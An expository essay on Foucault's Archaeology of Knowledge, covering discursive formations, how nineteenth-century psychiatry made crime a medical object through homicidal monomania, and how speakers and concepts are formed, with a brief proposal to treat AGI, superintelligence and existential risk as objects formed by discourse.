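# Foucault on how discourses form their objects, and the cases of AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

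## The question Foucault's book set out to answer

*The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969) is a book on historical method by Michel Foucault (1926–1984), a French philosopher and historian best known for his studies of psychiatry, medicine, prisons and sexuality. Its subject is discourse, by which Foucault meant the practice of making statements in a field such as psychiatry or economics, together with the institutions and procedures that the practice draws on. He wanted to know what holds such a practice together over time, and why people become able to talk about certain things within it when they do.

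Foucault's main example is madness. Over some two centuries, European doctors diagnosed it, judges ruled on it and police locked people up for it. Foucault argued that they were not all speaking of the same thing. What an eighteenth-century physician described was different from what a court recognised in its sentences or the police in their arrests. The illnesses that Philippe Pinel saw in the Paris asylums around 1800 were also different from the ones that Eugen Bleuler treated in Zurich a hundred years later: "we are not dealing with the same madmen." Yet the statements do seem to belong together, and if a common subject does not unite them, something else must.

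### Where the question came from

Foucault came to the problem through his earlier books. *History of Madness* (1961) traced how Europeans came to regard the mad as ill, *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963) dealt with the beginnings of modern medicine, and *The Order of Things* (1966) with the sciences of life, labour and language. The 1969 book, which he finished early in 1968, is the only one of his major works that contains no historical study, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault (1926–1984)*. In it he tried to state the method behind the other three and to correct them. He now thought that in *History of Madness* he had come close to assuming a single anonymous subject to whom history happens. *The Order of Things* could give readers the impression that each age has one outlook, which shows in everything people wrote at the time. Both mistakes make the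 unity of a discourse too easy to explain, because a collective mind or a spirit of the age could explain the unity of any set of statements.

Two French historians of science influenced the project. Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962) held that a science, besides accumulating results, breaks at certain thresholds with the everyday experience and the motives from which it began. Georges Canguilhem (1904–1995), who sponsored Foucault's doctoral thesis, wrote the history of concepts in biology and medicine as a history of changing rules of use, where others had seen one idea slowly getting clearer. Krarup (2021) notes in *Archaeological Methodology* that Canguilhem would not accept an earlier author as a forerunner merely for using the word "reflex", when the word had belonged to a quite different body of theory and so expressed a different concept.

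Foucault took this suspicion much further. Bachelard and Canguilhem worked on sciences, whose practitioners at least aim at coherence and truth. Foucault wanted to read novels, philosophical treatises and decrees about houses of confinement side by side, and these were not written to cohere with one another. So he could not assume that they formed a whole.

### What "archaeology" means

Foucault called his method archaeology, and it treats what people said as monuments rather than documents. A historian who treats a text as a document uses it to learn about something else, such as what its author meant or what really happened. Treating it as a monument means describing it as it stands and how it relates to the other monuments around it. The name "archaeology" is a little misleading, since Foucault said it implied neither a search for beginnings nor digging beneath the surface.

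The unit of this description is the statement, which means signs taken as something said at a particular place and time. A statement may be a sentence, but it may also be a table or a graph. Foucault distinguished his question about statements from two more familiar ones. A linguist asks what rules someone used to construct a sentence, and so what other sentences the same rules would allow. A finite set of rules allows infinitely many sentences. A historian of thought asks what the speaker intended or revealed unintentionally. Foucault asked why this statement appeared and not some other in its place. People have made a finite number of statements, however large, and nobody ever says most of what grammar permits.

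To keep the question open, Foucault suspended the units into which people usually sort texts: the book, the author's collected works, the tradition, and the influence of one writer on another. None of these units is self-evident. Nietzsche's works, for example, include published books and student dissertations, but it is hard to say on what principle they include or exclude his notebooks, which mix sketches for aphorisms with laundry bills. Foucault argued that somebody has to construct such groupings, and that historians should examine the rules for doing so before relying on the results. He did not claim that authors or books are illusions. Similarly, archaeology leaves speakers' intentions aside without denying that they exist.

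### Four proposals that failed

After suspending the usual units, Foucault took some familiar groupings, such as medicine, grammar and political economy, and tried out four accounts of what might unify each. He had already gone through these accounts in a reply to the Epistemology Circle, a group of young philosophers in Paris (Kingston University, *Synopsis of Michel Foucault, 'Réponse au Cercle d'épistémologie'*).

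Foucault rejected the obvious answer, that statements belong to one discourse because they refer to a common object, as statements in psychopathology would refer to madness. He had two reasons. The stronger claim is that everything people said in naming, dividing, explaining and judging mental illness went into constituting it, so nobody can consult madness itself to learn what people could have said of it in a given period. The other is the historical observation that the object kept changing, from the clinic to the courtroom and from one generation of doctors to the next. A reader could accept the history and still believe in some underlying affliction that all these people described badly and from different sides. The claim about constitution is much harder to reconcile with that belief, and it has caused most of the difficulty in later arguments over the book. But the history is enough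 to show that a common object cannot be what unifies a discourse, since the object changes while the discourse continues.

Retreating to something narrower, such as melancholia or neurosis, does not help, since each of these discourses also worked on its object until it had become a different one. Webb (2013), in *Foucault's Archaeology*, compares the case of "mass", which is constant in Newton's physics and convertible into energy in Einstein's. Some philosophers have concluded from such examples that rival theories cannot be compared at all. On Webb's reading Foucault stopped well short of this, because a historian can usually describe the intermediate steps by which one object gave way to another. Foucault proposed to look for unity in those steps, that is, in the rules that let various objects appear, together or in turn, and that govern their transformation. (How such rules work in detail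 is the matter of his next chapter.)

A second possibility was that a common style unites a discourse. Foucault had once thought that nineteenth-century medicine hung together because doctors looked at the body in the same way, divided up what they saw along the same lines and described it in the same vocabulary, so that medicine became a series of descriptions. He later rejected this view for two reasons. First, the descriptions could not be separated from the rest of medical discourse, which included hypotheses about life and death, ethical choices, decisions about treatment, institutional regulations and models for teaching. Second, the way doctors described the body kept changing. Doctors who had looked, listened and felt went on to use microscopes and biological tests, and files and instruments took over much of the recording that doctors had done at the bedside. Anyone who defined this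 medicine strictly by its style would have to say that it lost its unity as soon as it appeared, and would find it fully present only in a couple of authors, the anatomist Xavier Bichat and René Laennec, inventor of the stethoscope. Foucault therefore needed to explain how bedside descriptions, laboratory procedures, statistics and hospital rules could all belong to one practice.

Foucault also considered whether a fixed set of concepts unifies a discourse. He tested the idea on the general grammar that French scholars wrote from the middle of the seventeenth century, beginning with Claude Lancelot and his colleagues at Port-Royal, to the end of the eighteenth. At first sight its concepts form a definite system. Every sentence expresses a judgement, the verb links subject to predicate, and a word is the sign of a representation. Some later concepts fit this system, such as the grammatical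 complement, which Nicolas Beauzée introduced. But grammarians of the same period also proposed ideas that do not fit, including that sounds were originally expressive in themselves, that words preserve an obscure primitive knowledge, and that a verb is simply the name of an action. The last of these is incompatible with Lancelot's account of the verb. Foucault preferred to count such incompatibility among the facts about the discourse, rather than conclude that grammar was never a single discourse. He asked in what order the concepts emerged and how far apart they stood.

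Foucault last considered whether a common theme unifies a discourse. Historians often trace the idea of evolution from eighteenth-century writers such as Benoît de Maillet and Denis Diderot to Darwin, and in its most general wording it may well be the same idea. But the earlier writers had in mind a continuous kinship of species, either present from the start or filled in over time, whereas nineteenth-century biologists described separate groups of organisms and how an organism interacts with its environment. The theme therefore runs through two discourses. In economics, Foucault found opposing views within one discourse. The Physiocrats, a French school under François Quesnay, gave landed property the first place in economic life, and their opponents disagreed. Yet both sides defined coinage, explained prices and calculated labour costs in the same way. They disagreed about whether value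 forms through exchange or through payment for the day's work, and their shared concepts allowed either answer. A common theme is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a single discourse. It may be better to identify a discourse by the choices it leaves open than by the choice any one speaker makes.

### From scatter to rule

Each time Foucault looked for something constant, he found variety. His decisive step was to stop looking for a constant, describe the variety itself, and see whether it had any order.

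An example from linguistics may help explain how a scatter can be regular. Latin *pater*, *piscis* and *pes* correspond to English *father*, *fish* and *foot*. A single change from *p* to *f* would mean little, but a series of such changes is evidence that the languages share an ancestor and diverged at a definite point. A pattern in how they differ links the two sets of words. Krarup takes the example from Georges Dumézil, a scholar of Indo-European myth who was Foucault's mentor, and argues that Foucault got both the comparative method and the word "archaeology" from him. Foucault publicly acknowledged his debt to Dumézil's method. The origin of the word is less certain, because Foucault once traced it to Kant, though without naming the text.

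Foucault calls a group of statements a discursive formation when it shows a "system of dispersion", meaning some regularity in how its objects, types of statement, concepts and thematic choices are ordered, correlated and transformed. He chose the term to avoid "science", "theory" and "ideology", each of which would have assumed too much in advance. The rules of formation are the conditions under which those four kinds of element appear, coexist, persist, change and vanish in a discursive formation.

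Foucault uses "regularity" to mean a statement's dependence on the conditions that made it possible to say such a thing in its field, not how often it is said. An unexpected discovery is therefore as regular as the textbook that repeats it. Identical sentences can also belong to different formations. Economists from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth connected prices with the quantity of money in circulation, sometimes in the same words and by the same reasoning. Foucault held that John Locke and the marginalist economists of the nineteenth century were nonetheless making different statements, because the objects and concepts around them had changed.

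The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003) describes the rules as going beyond those of grammar and logic and operating beneath the awareness of the people whose thought they limit. Krarup stresses that their main use is to explain how people can contradict each other within one discourse, as Quesnay and his opponents did. The rules do not identify what causes one discursive formation to give way to the next, and critics have doubted whether rules of this kind explain anything at all. Foucault wrote that he had no proof that the formations he isolated would match medicine, economics or grammar as commonly understood, or that his descriptions would help decide which of these deserved to be called sciences.

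### The same question about artificial intelligence

Three terms in current debate can be examined as Foucault examined madness. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though its exact definition is disputed. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Engineers, investors, philosophers and legislators all use these terms, but they may be talking about different things, rather than disagreeing only about how near or how dangerous the same things are. When Foucault examined the historical record on madness, he found that statements about it did not all refer to one common object.

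Foucault himself saw a difficulty in applying his analysis to the present. He argued that people cannot fully describe the rules they are speaking within, and that such rules become clearer as time separates us from them. His own cases were mostly a century old or more. Even so, he thought the analysis should come as close to the present as it could, and in the reply to the Epistemology Circle he admitted to being in much the same position: "I am analysing the space in which I speak." So we can at least ask whether AGI, superintelligence and existential risk are objects that a discourse has formed by rules its speakers need not know. If they are, we still have to settle whether we have learned something about the machines and the dangers, or only about how people have come to talk about them.

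## How a discourse forms its objects

Foucault developed his account of objects using a single case, psychopathology (the medical study of mental disorder) from the nineteenth century onwards. He started with that century partly because hospitals then began to confine mad people in a new way. Several ideas of his own day also go back to doctors of that period, such as Pinel and his pupil Jean-Étienne Esquirol. The intelligence quotient, for example, descends from their notion of imbecility, and paranoia from "monomania", a madness limited to one idea or impulse. Foucault thought that anyone who tries to trace such ideas further back soon loses track of them.

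Foucault used "object" to mean whatever people in a discourse can name, describe, classify and argue about, such as a disease, a kind of act or a type of person. The objects of psychopathology were oddly varied. Hallucinations and speech disorders had long counted as signs of madness, and nineteenth-century psychiatrists added minor oddities of behaviour, sexual deviations, hypnosis, lesions of the nervous system and crime. Foucault sought a rule of formation for this changing set of objects.

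### Surfaces, authorities and grids

Foucault looked first at surfaces of emergence, the social settings where differences first appear that a discourse can then make into its objects. For psychopathology these included the family, the immediate social group, the workplace and the religious community. Each has norms and tolerates some departure from them, but beyond a certain point its members demand that the offender be excluded. Each also had its own ways of naming mad people and keeping them at a distance, and in the nineteenth century each handed medicine at least the job of explaining them.

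These settings were old, but Foucault thought that art, sexuality and penal law began to work as surfaces only in this period. Psychiatrists observed and analysed departures from sexual custom for the first time. The change was sharper in penal law. Earlier courts had treated madness as an excuse and so kept it carefully apart from crime, but now criminality itself became a form of deviance more or less related to madness.

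Webb points out that a surface affects how objects compare with one another. Two habits that seem equally strange at the family dinner table might seem very different from each other in a painter's studio.

An authority of delimitation is a body with the standing to say what counts as a given object. Medicine was the chief authority on madness, and Foucault used the word "medicine" to cover a profession, an institution with its own rules, a body of knowledge and a standing that the public, the courts and the government accepted. Lawyers were also authorities, because they defined excuses, extenuating circumstances and danger to society, and so were religious authorities, who separated mystical experience from illness. Foucault also included literary and art critics, because they were coming to treat a work less as something to judge by taste and more as a language to interpret. On Webb's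 reading, a body only needs other people to accept its decisions and act on them to be an authority.

The third element is the grid of specification, a system by which doctors divided, contrasted and grouped the kinds of madness. Foucault named four: the soul, seen as a ranked set of faculties; the body, seen as a volume of connected organs; the patient's life history, in which traces of earlier phases could become active again; and the correlations between nerves and mind. The grid affects what a doctor looks for. A doctor who thinks in terms of faculties will ask whether a patient's reason or will is disturbed, while one who thinks in terms of life histories will ask about childhood and earlier episodes, and may well classify the same patient differently.

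The scheme also works outside psychiatry. Kusch (1991), in *Foucault's Strata and Fields*, applied it to the "spring of the air", the elasticity that Robert Boyle investigated with an air-pump in seventeenth-century England. Kusch took the history from a study by Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer. The surfaces of emergence were the laboratory and the assembly room of the Royal Society. Boyle and his followers were the authorities, since they decided who could enter, whose observations were credible and who could publish. Their grid combined older ideas about particles and mechanisms with new concepts for the air's behaviour, and it kept the language of fact strictly apart from the language of theory. The example shows that we can describe surfaces, authorities and grids even for an object like the pressure of the air, which hardly anyone thinks Boyle's circle made up.

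### Why the list is not enough

Immediately after setting out these three elements, Foucault called the description inadequate because it suggests that families, courts and churches supply finished objects that psychiatrists only have to label. Families do not decide who is mad and present the patients for confirmation, and a court does not, by itself, see paranoia behind a murder or neurosis behind a sexual offence. A family may see only a son who will not work and who frightens the neighbours, and much has to happen before he becomes a psychiatric case.

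The other problem is that Foucault had promised a system of formation, but he lists these factors without explaining why they belong together or why someone should not add five more.

Foucault thought that both faults had the same remedy, which was to recognize that objects arise from relations among the settings, authorities and classifications. He used the example of crime to show how this happens.

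### How crime became a medical object

From Esquirol onwards, psychiatrists wrote about homicide, suicide, crimes of passion, sexual offences, vagrancy and certain kinds of theft. Through these they arrived at further objects, such as heredity, perversion and the criminal impulse. Foucault goes through several actual trials in a 1978 lecture, included in *Politics Philosophy Culture*, a collection of his later interviews and writings, but the 1969 book describes none.

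The cases are killings from 1800 to 1835 that doctors discussed repeatedly. Henriette Cornier, a servant in Paris, persuaded a neighbour to leave her daughter with her, then cut off the child's head and threw it out of the window. She had prepared the killing, made no attempt to hide it and could not explain it. In Scotland, John Howison killed an old woman he hardly knew and stole nothing. Until then, criminal courts had considered insanity only when the accused suffered from dementia or imbecility, which were lasting conditions, or from *furor*, a passing frenzy. These conditions were so easy to recognise that people debated whether the court needed a doctor at all, but Cornier showed no sign of any of them.

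For such cases psychiatrists proposed homicidal monomania, a madness whose only symptom might be the crime itself. Esquirol described a form of monomania in which patients commit acts that their conscience condemns and their will can no longer restrain. *Diagnosing Homicidal Mania* (Eigen, 2010) quotes a translation of Esquirol in which such acts are "involuntary, instinctive, and irresistible".

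Foucault did not deny that some psychiatrists noticed a resemblance between certain criminals and the patients in the asylum. He asked what made it possible for them to notice it, and how later doctors could take up this supposed discovery, correct it or disprove it. Monomania suits his argument because there was so little to notice, since the illness might give no sign before the killing. Doctors of Pinel's generation had also protested against locking up the mad with criminals, so their successors were renewing a connection that Pinel's generation had tried hard to break. And psychiatrists gave up the diagnosis shortly before 1870, yet crime remained one of their subjects. Even if the early psychiatrists had noticed something real and merely described it badly, as someone who sees this as a discovery could reply, that would not explain why the description took a medical form, or why it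 did so then.

Foucault also rejected the social explanation that crime became a medical matter because of bourgeois norms, tighter policing, a new criminal code or a rise in crime. He agreed that all of these processes were at work, but held that they could not by themselves form objects for psychiatrists. More policing, for instance, leads to more prisoners without making a prisoner's grandparents relevant to the case.

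Foucault argued in 1978 that the new codes had hardly changed the legal position of the insane. Guignard (2025), in *La peligrosidad y el individuo peligroso en la historiografía francesa*, a survey of French historical research since Foucault, quotes article 64 of the French code of 1810. Under this article there was no crime if the accused was in a state of dementia at the time, or if a force he could not resist compelled him. This divides people into the mad and the criminal, and leaves no place for someone who is partly mad or dangerous by character.

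Guignard corrects Foucault's claim that psychiatry entered penal law only "from below", through the daily business of punishment, and finds that it also entered through legislation. Thomas Riboud, the deputy who reported on this part of the code in 1810, explained that it was meant to assess how far a person's will had directed the act. Legislators were therefore already interested in the mind of the accused before the great monomania trials, and the code seems to have played a more active part than Foucault allowed.

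Instead of these explanations, Foucault listed five relations that psychiatrists had used. He listed them in one dense paragraph without citing any documents, but Guignard's survey contains material that fits each of them.

Penal categories came to correspond to types of character. Lawyers had their classes of offence and degrees of diminished responsibility, while doctors had faculties, aptitudes, stages of development and hereditary temperaments. Once people could match the two scales, an offender's make-up could affect the sentence. French law was slow to accept this. In 1885 the Court of Cassation, the highest court of appeal, first upheld a lighter sentence for a man whom the judges considered responsible but lacking the ordinary degree of judgement. A 1905 circular then called for medical experts to report any anomalies that fell short of article 64 but might reduce responsibility.

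Judges and doctors also divided a decision between them. Psychiatrists left it entirely to the court to define the crime, establish the circumstances and fix the punishment, but claimed the right to analyse where the crime came from and how far the accused was responsible for it. Judges asked for medical opinions because punishment was now supposed to reform the offender, and it was hard to know what to reform in Cornier when nobody knew why she had killed. They quite often rejected the opinions they received. According to Guignard, courts in the Paris region were hostile to the diagnosis of monomania, while the court at Rennes, which got on better with its doctors, was more receptive. Psychiatric reports figured in fewer than 2% of trials before 1865.

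The police inquiry began to resemble the clinical examination. Magistrates collected evidence through interrogation and investigation, and doctors through questionnaires, examinations and the patient's biography. In December 1854 the prosecutor in the case of Jules Rousse sent out a list of questions asking what Rousse had read, when he had last gone to confession, whether he had friends or secret vices, and whether he was cruel to animals. None of these questions was about the offence, and a doctor could have copied the answers into a case history.

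The next relation connects norms with symptoms. Conduct that broke a family, sexual or penal norm became a sign that doctors could look up in a table of diseases. From about the 1840s, sexual deviation was their favourite example of an illness that affects the instincts but leaves thought mostly intact. In 1886 the psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing could use sadism to explain the kind of monstrous crime that had baffled magistrates sixty years earlier.

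Finally, Foucault related the prison to the hospital. A hospital confines people to treat them and has criteria of cure, while a prison confines them as a punishment and has criteria of good conduct. When both are available for the same person, people can argue about where that person belongs. France eventually set up places that combined features of both. A secure section at Bicêtre, near Paris, opened in 1840 with 34 places for "criminal lunatics". From 1876 the prison at Gaillon in Normandy had a ward for convicts who went mad during their sentences. The ward belonged to the prison administration, but a doctor ran it.

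The dates are awkward for Foucault, because if these relations made it possible for crime to become a medical object, they should have been in place when it did. Doctors were already arguing over homicidal monomania in the 1820s, well before the section at Bicêtre, the Rousse questionnaire or the ruling of 1885. He could answer that psychiatrists were already relating prison to hospital whenever they argued that a killer belonged in the hospital, and that the buildings came later. This seems fair for the prison and the hospital, but less convincing for graded responsibility, since the defenders of monomania could use the old all-or-nothing rule, and courts did sometimes apply article 64 on that ground. It may be better to think of the medical criminal as an object that formed in stages, as more of the five relations came into use.

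In the 1978 lecture, Foucault also explained why psychiatrists wanted the connection, which the 1969 chapter does not do. He argued that psychiatry had gained its standing partly as a kind of public hygiene, which protected society from dangers hidden in human behaviour. Homicidal monomania was the extreme case, because it did the greatest harm with the least warning, and only a specialist could hope to foresee it. This explanation appeals to power and interest, whereas the five relations describe how crime could become a medical object but not what anyone stood to gain from it.

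The example shows what Foucault meant by the regularity he required of a discursive formation. For objects, this regularity is a group of relations that gives each object its place and can produce incompatible objects without itself changing. Monomania was a hidden illness that might strike once and vanish, whereas degeneration, one of the ideas that replaced it, developed over years and even generations and showed itself in many different symptoms. Doctors from the two camps would have disagreed completely about Cornier, but doctors from either camp could have testified about her, asked about her past and disputed whether she should go to prison. On Kusch's reading, Foucault counts objects from different periods as part of one series if they emerged under the same social, institutional and conceptual conditions.

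It follows, in Foucault's words, that "one cannot speak of anything at any time". An object does not already exist in complete form, hidden only by prejudice. Webb warns that this does not mean the objects are unreal, or that people could make them disappear by talking differently. He compares them with mathematical objects as the French philosopher Jean Cavaillès understood them. On this view, mathematicians construct their objects by operating on earlier ones, rather than finding or inventing them. The relations that form an object are also not parts of it. Examining a murderer would not reveal the rivalry between doctors and judges, for example, although that rivalry helped to turn murderers into patients.

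### Three kinds of relation

The word "relation" is doing a lot of work here, and Foucault distinguished three kinds.

Foucault called relations primary when they hold whatever anyone says about them. In the nineteenth century, for example, the bourgeois family had real connections with the courts, which a historian can study without reading any psychiatry. Secondary, or reflexive, relations are those that psychiatrists described in their theories, such as how family life leads to crime. Foucault noted that what psychiatrists said about the family did not reproduce the real dependencies. Discursive relations are those that psychiatrists had to establish in order to have an object, such as criminality, to theorise about. One of these was the match between family norms and a table of symptoms, which allowed a doctor to see a child's disobedience as an early sign of disease. The doctor could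 rely on this match without ever putting it into words.

Suppose a psychiatrist of the time claimed that drunken fathers have criminal sons. Any actual link between the fathers' drinking and the sons' crimes would be a primary relation. The link the psychiatrist asserts is a secondary relation. The discursive relations allowed a father's drinking to count as medical evidence about his son's crime, and they could hold even if the claim was false.

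Foucault located these relations at the limit of discourse. They are the connections that people have to make in practice before they can name, classify or explain a given object. They are not inside discourse in the way that grammar and logic are, because they do not connect words or derive one proposition from another. Nor are they outside pressures that might force people to say certain things.

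Foucault did not work out how discursive relations depend on primary ones. He named their interplay as a problem and remarked that dependencies at the primary level do not always carry over into the formation of objects. Dominique Lecourt, a French Marxist philosopher of science, reviewed the book in 1970. His essay has since appeared in English together with an obituary by Droit, *Dominique Lecourt (1944–2022)*. Lecourt welcomed the idea that discourse has a material existence in institutions, but complained that Foucault could not connect its history with the rest of society. The case of crime partly supports this complaint. In 1969 Foucault granted that policing and bourgeois norms played some part but called them insufficient, and he never said how large their part was.

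### What a statement is about

Foucault avoided asking who was really mad in 1820, or whether the witches of earlier centuries were unrecognised mental patients. He allowed that someone could write such a history, but his own aim was to "dispense with 'things'". Doctors' statements about homicidal monomania were surely about something, yet Foucault later called it "an entirely fictitious entity". He resolves this puzzle in a later chapter of the 1969 book, where he asks what turns a row of signs into a statement.

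Foucault begins with the letters A, Z, E, R, T on a French typewriter keyboard, which are not a statement. The same letters printed in the same order in a typing manual are a statement, because they give the order of letters that French typewriters use. The fact that the manual copies the letters doesn't explain the difference, since keyboards are also copies of a model. The difference is that the letters in the manual have a relation to something they are about, and those on the keyboard do not.

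Foucault distinguishes this relation from the one between a proposition, which is what a sentence asserts, and its referent, which is the thing the proposition picks out. Some propositions have no referent. There is no golden mountain, for example, so nobody can verify that the golden mountain is in California. According to Foucault, logicians conclude that the denial is no more and no less true than the assertion. Not all logicians agree, since Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The present king of France is bald" is false because it implies that there is such a king. But even when a proposition has no referent, it doesn't follow that the statement is about nothing.

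Foucault argued instead that we have to know what sort of thing a statement deals with before we can say that its referent is missing. If the sentence about the golden mountain comes from a novel, it can be true or false depending on what the novel's world contains. "The present king of France is bald" lacks a referent only if we take it to be about current political facts. It would have had one in 1700, when Louis XIV was king, and Webb suggests that it could also be about the actors in a play.

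The same goes for "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which linguists use as an example of a grammatical sentence without meaning. To call it meaningless, we must already have ruled out that it describes a dream, belongs to a poem or carries a coded message. Even as a linguist's example, it is about something, namely the rules of the language.

Every statement therefore presupposes a domain of possible objects, which Foucault called its referential. It consists of "laws of possibility, rules of existence" for whatever the statement names or describes. The domain might be material things with observable properties, fictitious things with arbitrary ones, or places with coordinates and distances between them. In Webb's example, "The estate is too small" is about acres if the domain is land and about money if it is inheritance. The same sentence can therefore make two statements, and different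 facts would make each one true.

Kusch restates the idea with the help of possible worlds, that is, complete ways that things might be. Philosophers of language often treat a proposition as picking out the set of possible worlds in which it is true. In a similar way, Kusch suggests, a statement has a "correlate", which consists of the domains in which it has reference. The referential lies one step further back. It consists of the conditions, including institutions, instruments and systems of concepts, that make those domains available at a given time. Since Foucault described the statement as a "function", Kusch represents any set of statements as a function in the mathematical sense:

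*f* : R × P × A × L → S

Here R stands for referentials, P for the positions that a speaker can take up, A for the fields of other statements to which a statement belongs, L for the limits within which people can repeat it as the same statement, and S for strings of signs. The notation shows how one string can belong to several statements, since a change in R, P, A or L makes a new statement. Taken literally, it also implies that these four together determine a single string, which seems too strong, because a doctor in a given position can usually say more than one thing. Foucault also did not separate correlate and referential as neatly as Kusch does.

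The referential is also connected to the formation of objects. According to the Kingston University synopsis, Foucault's earlier reply to the Epistemology Circle used the word for the system that distributes the objects of a whole discourse. In the 1969 book, each statement has a referential. The two uses are compatible if the surfaces, authorities and grids of psychiatry, and the relations among them, gave individual psychiatric statements a domain of possible objects.

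Foucault overstated the idea at one point, when he wrote that what a statement refers to "alone decides" whether the proposition has a referent. The referential settles what kind of looking would count as checking, and so whether the question makes sense. But even once we know that a sentence belongs to the geography of California, somebody still has to look at the mountains to find the answer.

Nobody in a court in 1750 could have made the statement "Henriette Cornier killed the child in a fit of homicidal monomania," or judged it false, because a madness that consisted only of a crime was not yet something that doctors or judges could find in a person. By the 1820s doctors could assert the statement, defence lawyers could rely on it, and prosecutors could look for evidence against it, for instance that Cornier had been the lover of the child's father, or was jealous of a happy family after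 having to abandon her own children. Fifty years later psychiatrists no longer believed in the illness and could say that the sentence had no referent, but the people who argued over it in the 1820s had known quite well what they were arguing about.

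## How speakers, concepts and theories are formed

In the 1820s any of Henriette Cornier's neighbours could have called her mad, but only a doctor could give the court a diagnosis of homicidal monomania. Rules for forming objects do not explain this difference, so Foucault added three more sets of rules, which concern who can speak in a discourse, how its concepts arise and how people come to hold rival theories within it.

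### Who may speak, and from where

Foucault used nineteenth-century clinical medicine to show how speakers are formed. Doctors described what they saw, told patients' life stories, interpreted signs, reasoned by analogy, compiled statistics and ran experiments. Foucault called such ways of speaking enunciative modalities, and asked what held them together in one practice.

Foucault began with the doctor's status. A doctor has to meet standards of competence and have a legal right to practise. He also has settled relations with judges, officials and sometimes priests, who have their own status. What he may decide depends on whether a patient consults him privately or the authorities call him in. Foucault thought that even the power of medical statements to heal depends partly on the status of the person who makes them. The doctor's status changed greatly at the end of the eighteenth century,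 when industrial societies began to treat the health of the population as an economic matter.

Doctors also speak from particular institutional sites. In a hospital, a ranked staff observes many patients continuously and by the same procedures, so doctors can work out how often something happens. A doctor in private practice sees fewer patients, and less systematically, but knows more about their families and surroundings. In the laboratory, doctors look for general truths about the body by the same experimental standards as physicists and chemists. Foucault's last site is the "library", which includes medical treatises, published case histories, and official figures on climate, epidemics and death rates. The site affects how much weight a statement has. Webb points out that a doctor's notes on a notepad differ from a report the same doctor writes on stamped hospital paper and sends through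 official channels.

Doctors' idea of a disease changed as the balance between these sites changed. Eighteenth-century doctors valued private practice above the hospital because they expected a disease, like a plant, to show its true nature in its natural surroundings. Nineteenth-century doctors could compare large numbers of cases in the hospital and disregard individual variations, and they came to describe a disease as an average process with a typical course.

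Finally, a doctor takes up various positions towards the patient. He questions the patient from a list, observes how an illness develops, and reads signs, as when he infers a hidden lesion from a sound in the chest. Instruments add further positions, since a microscope lets him go from symptoms and organs to tissues and cells.

Few of the elements of clinical medicine were new. Doctors had practised autopsy long before 1800. The anatomist Giovanni Battista Morgagni was already looking for the causes of disease inside the body in the mid-eighteenth century, and teaching hospitals had existed in Austria and Italy for decades. Bichat's concept of tissue was newer, but Foucault didn't think it could explain the change either. The important change was that doctors now connected these things in their practice. A doctor could question a patient on the ward, examine the body after death, compare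 his findings with the records of other cases and teach students from the result.

Foucault rejected two explanations of what unifies a science. Some philosophers trace its unity to reason itself, which fixes in advance what can count as knowledge, and historians may trace it to the outlook of its founders. Foucault argued that a doctor speaks from several places and in several positions, and that no single point of view unites them. For the same reason, he came to regret the phrase "medical gaze", which he had used in *The Birth of the Clinic*.

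Foucault's clearest argument uses a mathematical treatise. In the preface, the mathematician explains why he wrote it, and only he can be the "I" of those sentences. Later he writes that two quantities equal to a third are equal to each other, which anyone could assert at any time and in any language. When he writes "We have already shown that...", he speaks as someone who can rely on the earlier steps of the proof, whoever first worked them out. He wrote all three kinds of sentence but spoke from a different position in each. Foucault therefore described the subject of a statement as "a particular, vacant place" that different people can fill.

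This does not abolish the individual, and Webb notes that Foucault was interested throughout his career in how individuals become subjects. The argument explains authority well, since even a brilliant observer cannot issue a diagnosis without standing. It explains less fully how new positions arise. Somebody had to be among the first to connect autopsy findings with what doctors saw at the bedside, but Foucault deliberately left aside how doctors' interests shifted and who influenced them. He gave good reasons to doubt that medicine owes its unity to a founding mind, but these do not show that individuals made little difference to how it began.

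### Concepts in natural history

Foucault's main example of how concepts form was natural history, the study of plants and animals by European naturalists in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. These naturalists inherited "genus" and "species" from earlier writers but used them differently. They added the concept of structure, and the concept of organism came later. Foucault thought the important change was in how naturalists arranged their statements, rather than in the individual concepts, which a historian could trace separately.

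This arrangement includes the order in which statements follow one another. A botanist who records the form, number, arrangement and size of a flower's parts can then pick out the features that distinguish the plant and place it in a table beside others. A writer who starts from a plant's healing powers and the legends about it cannot easily do the same. Both may use the word "genus", but they arrive at it by different steps, so it has a different function for each of them.

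Foucault also asked which other statements naturalists had around them, and sorted these into three fields:

- The field of presence contains the statements from elsewhere that people take up in a discourse, whether they accept, criticise or reject them.
- The field of concomitance contains statements from other discourses, on quite different subjects, that people use as analogies, models, premises or higher authorities.
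- The field of memory contains statements that people no longer accept or discuss, but to which they can still relate their own ideas as descendants or as a break with the past.

The sixteenth-century Italian naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi combined observations, second-hand reports and poets' inventions in a single text on monsters. His field of presence included all three, while later naturalists had stricter criteria for what to admit. The eighteenth-century naturalists Carl Linnaeus and the Comte de Buffon had a field of concomitance that included cosmology, theology, biblical interpretation and mathematics as a general science of order. Renaissance writers on plants and animals hardly separated the field of memory from the field of presence. Naturalists from the botanist Joseph Pitton de Tournefort onwards had a distinct but rather small field of memory, and nineteenth-century biologists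 had a much larger one.

The third part of the arrangement is what Foucault called procedures of intervention, the things people may do to statements. Naturalists rewrote continuous descriptions as classificatory tables. Linnaeus and the French botanist Michel Adanson tried to put descriptions into a more artificial language. Others transferred a method of description from plants to animals, or from the surface of a body to its internal organs. Naturalists also narrowed the range in which descriptions of structure applied between Tournefort and Linnaeus, and widened it again between Buffon and Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu.

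Foucault again looked for unity in the relations between the items on this long list. In natural history, for example, the fixed order of description goes together with the technique of rewriting, because naturalists can turn descriptions into a table only if the descriptions cover the same things in the same order. Webb describes the unity of a discourse as a consistency between its ways of relating statements, and stresses that this regularity is not a binding law. Foucault called this level "preconceptual". The term refers to the rules for combining statements, which apply to everyone who speaks in the field, and not to a layer of raw experience beneath language. He gave no measure of how regular the relations must be to amount to a discursive formation.

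### Two theories of value

Foucault used the word "strategy" for a theory or theme that a discourse makes possible. He admitted that this was the least developed part of his method. His book about madness had concentrated on objects, his book about the clinic on speakers, and *The Order of Things* mainly on concepts.

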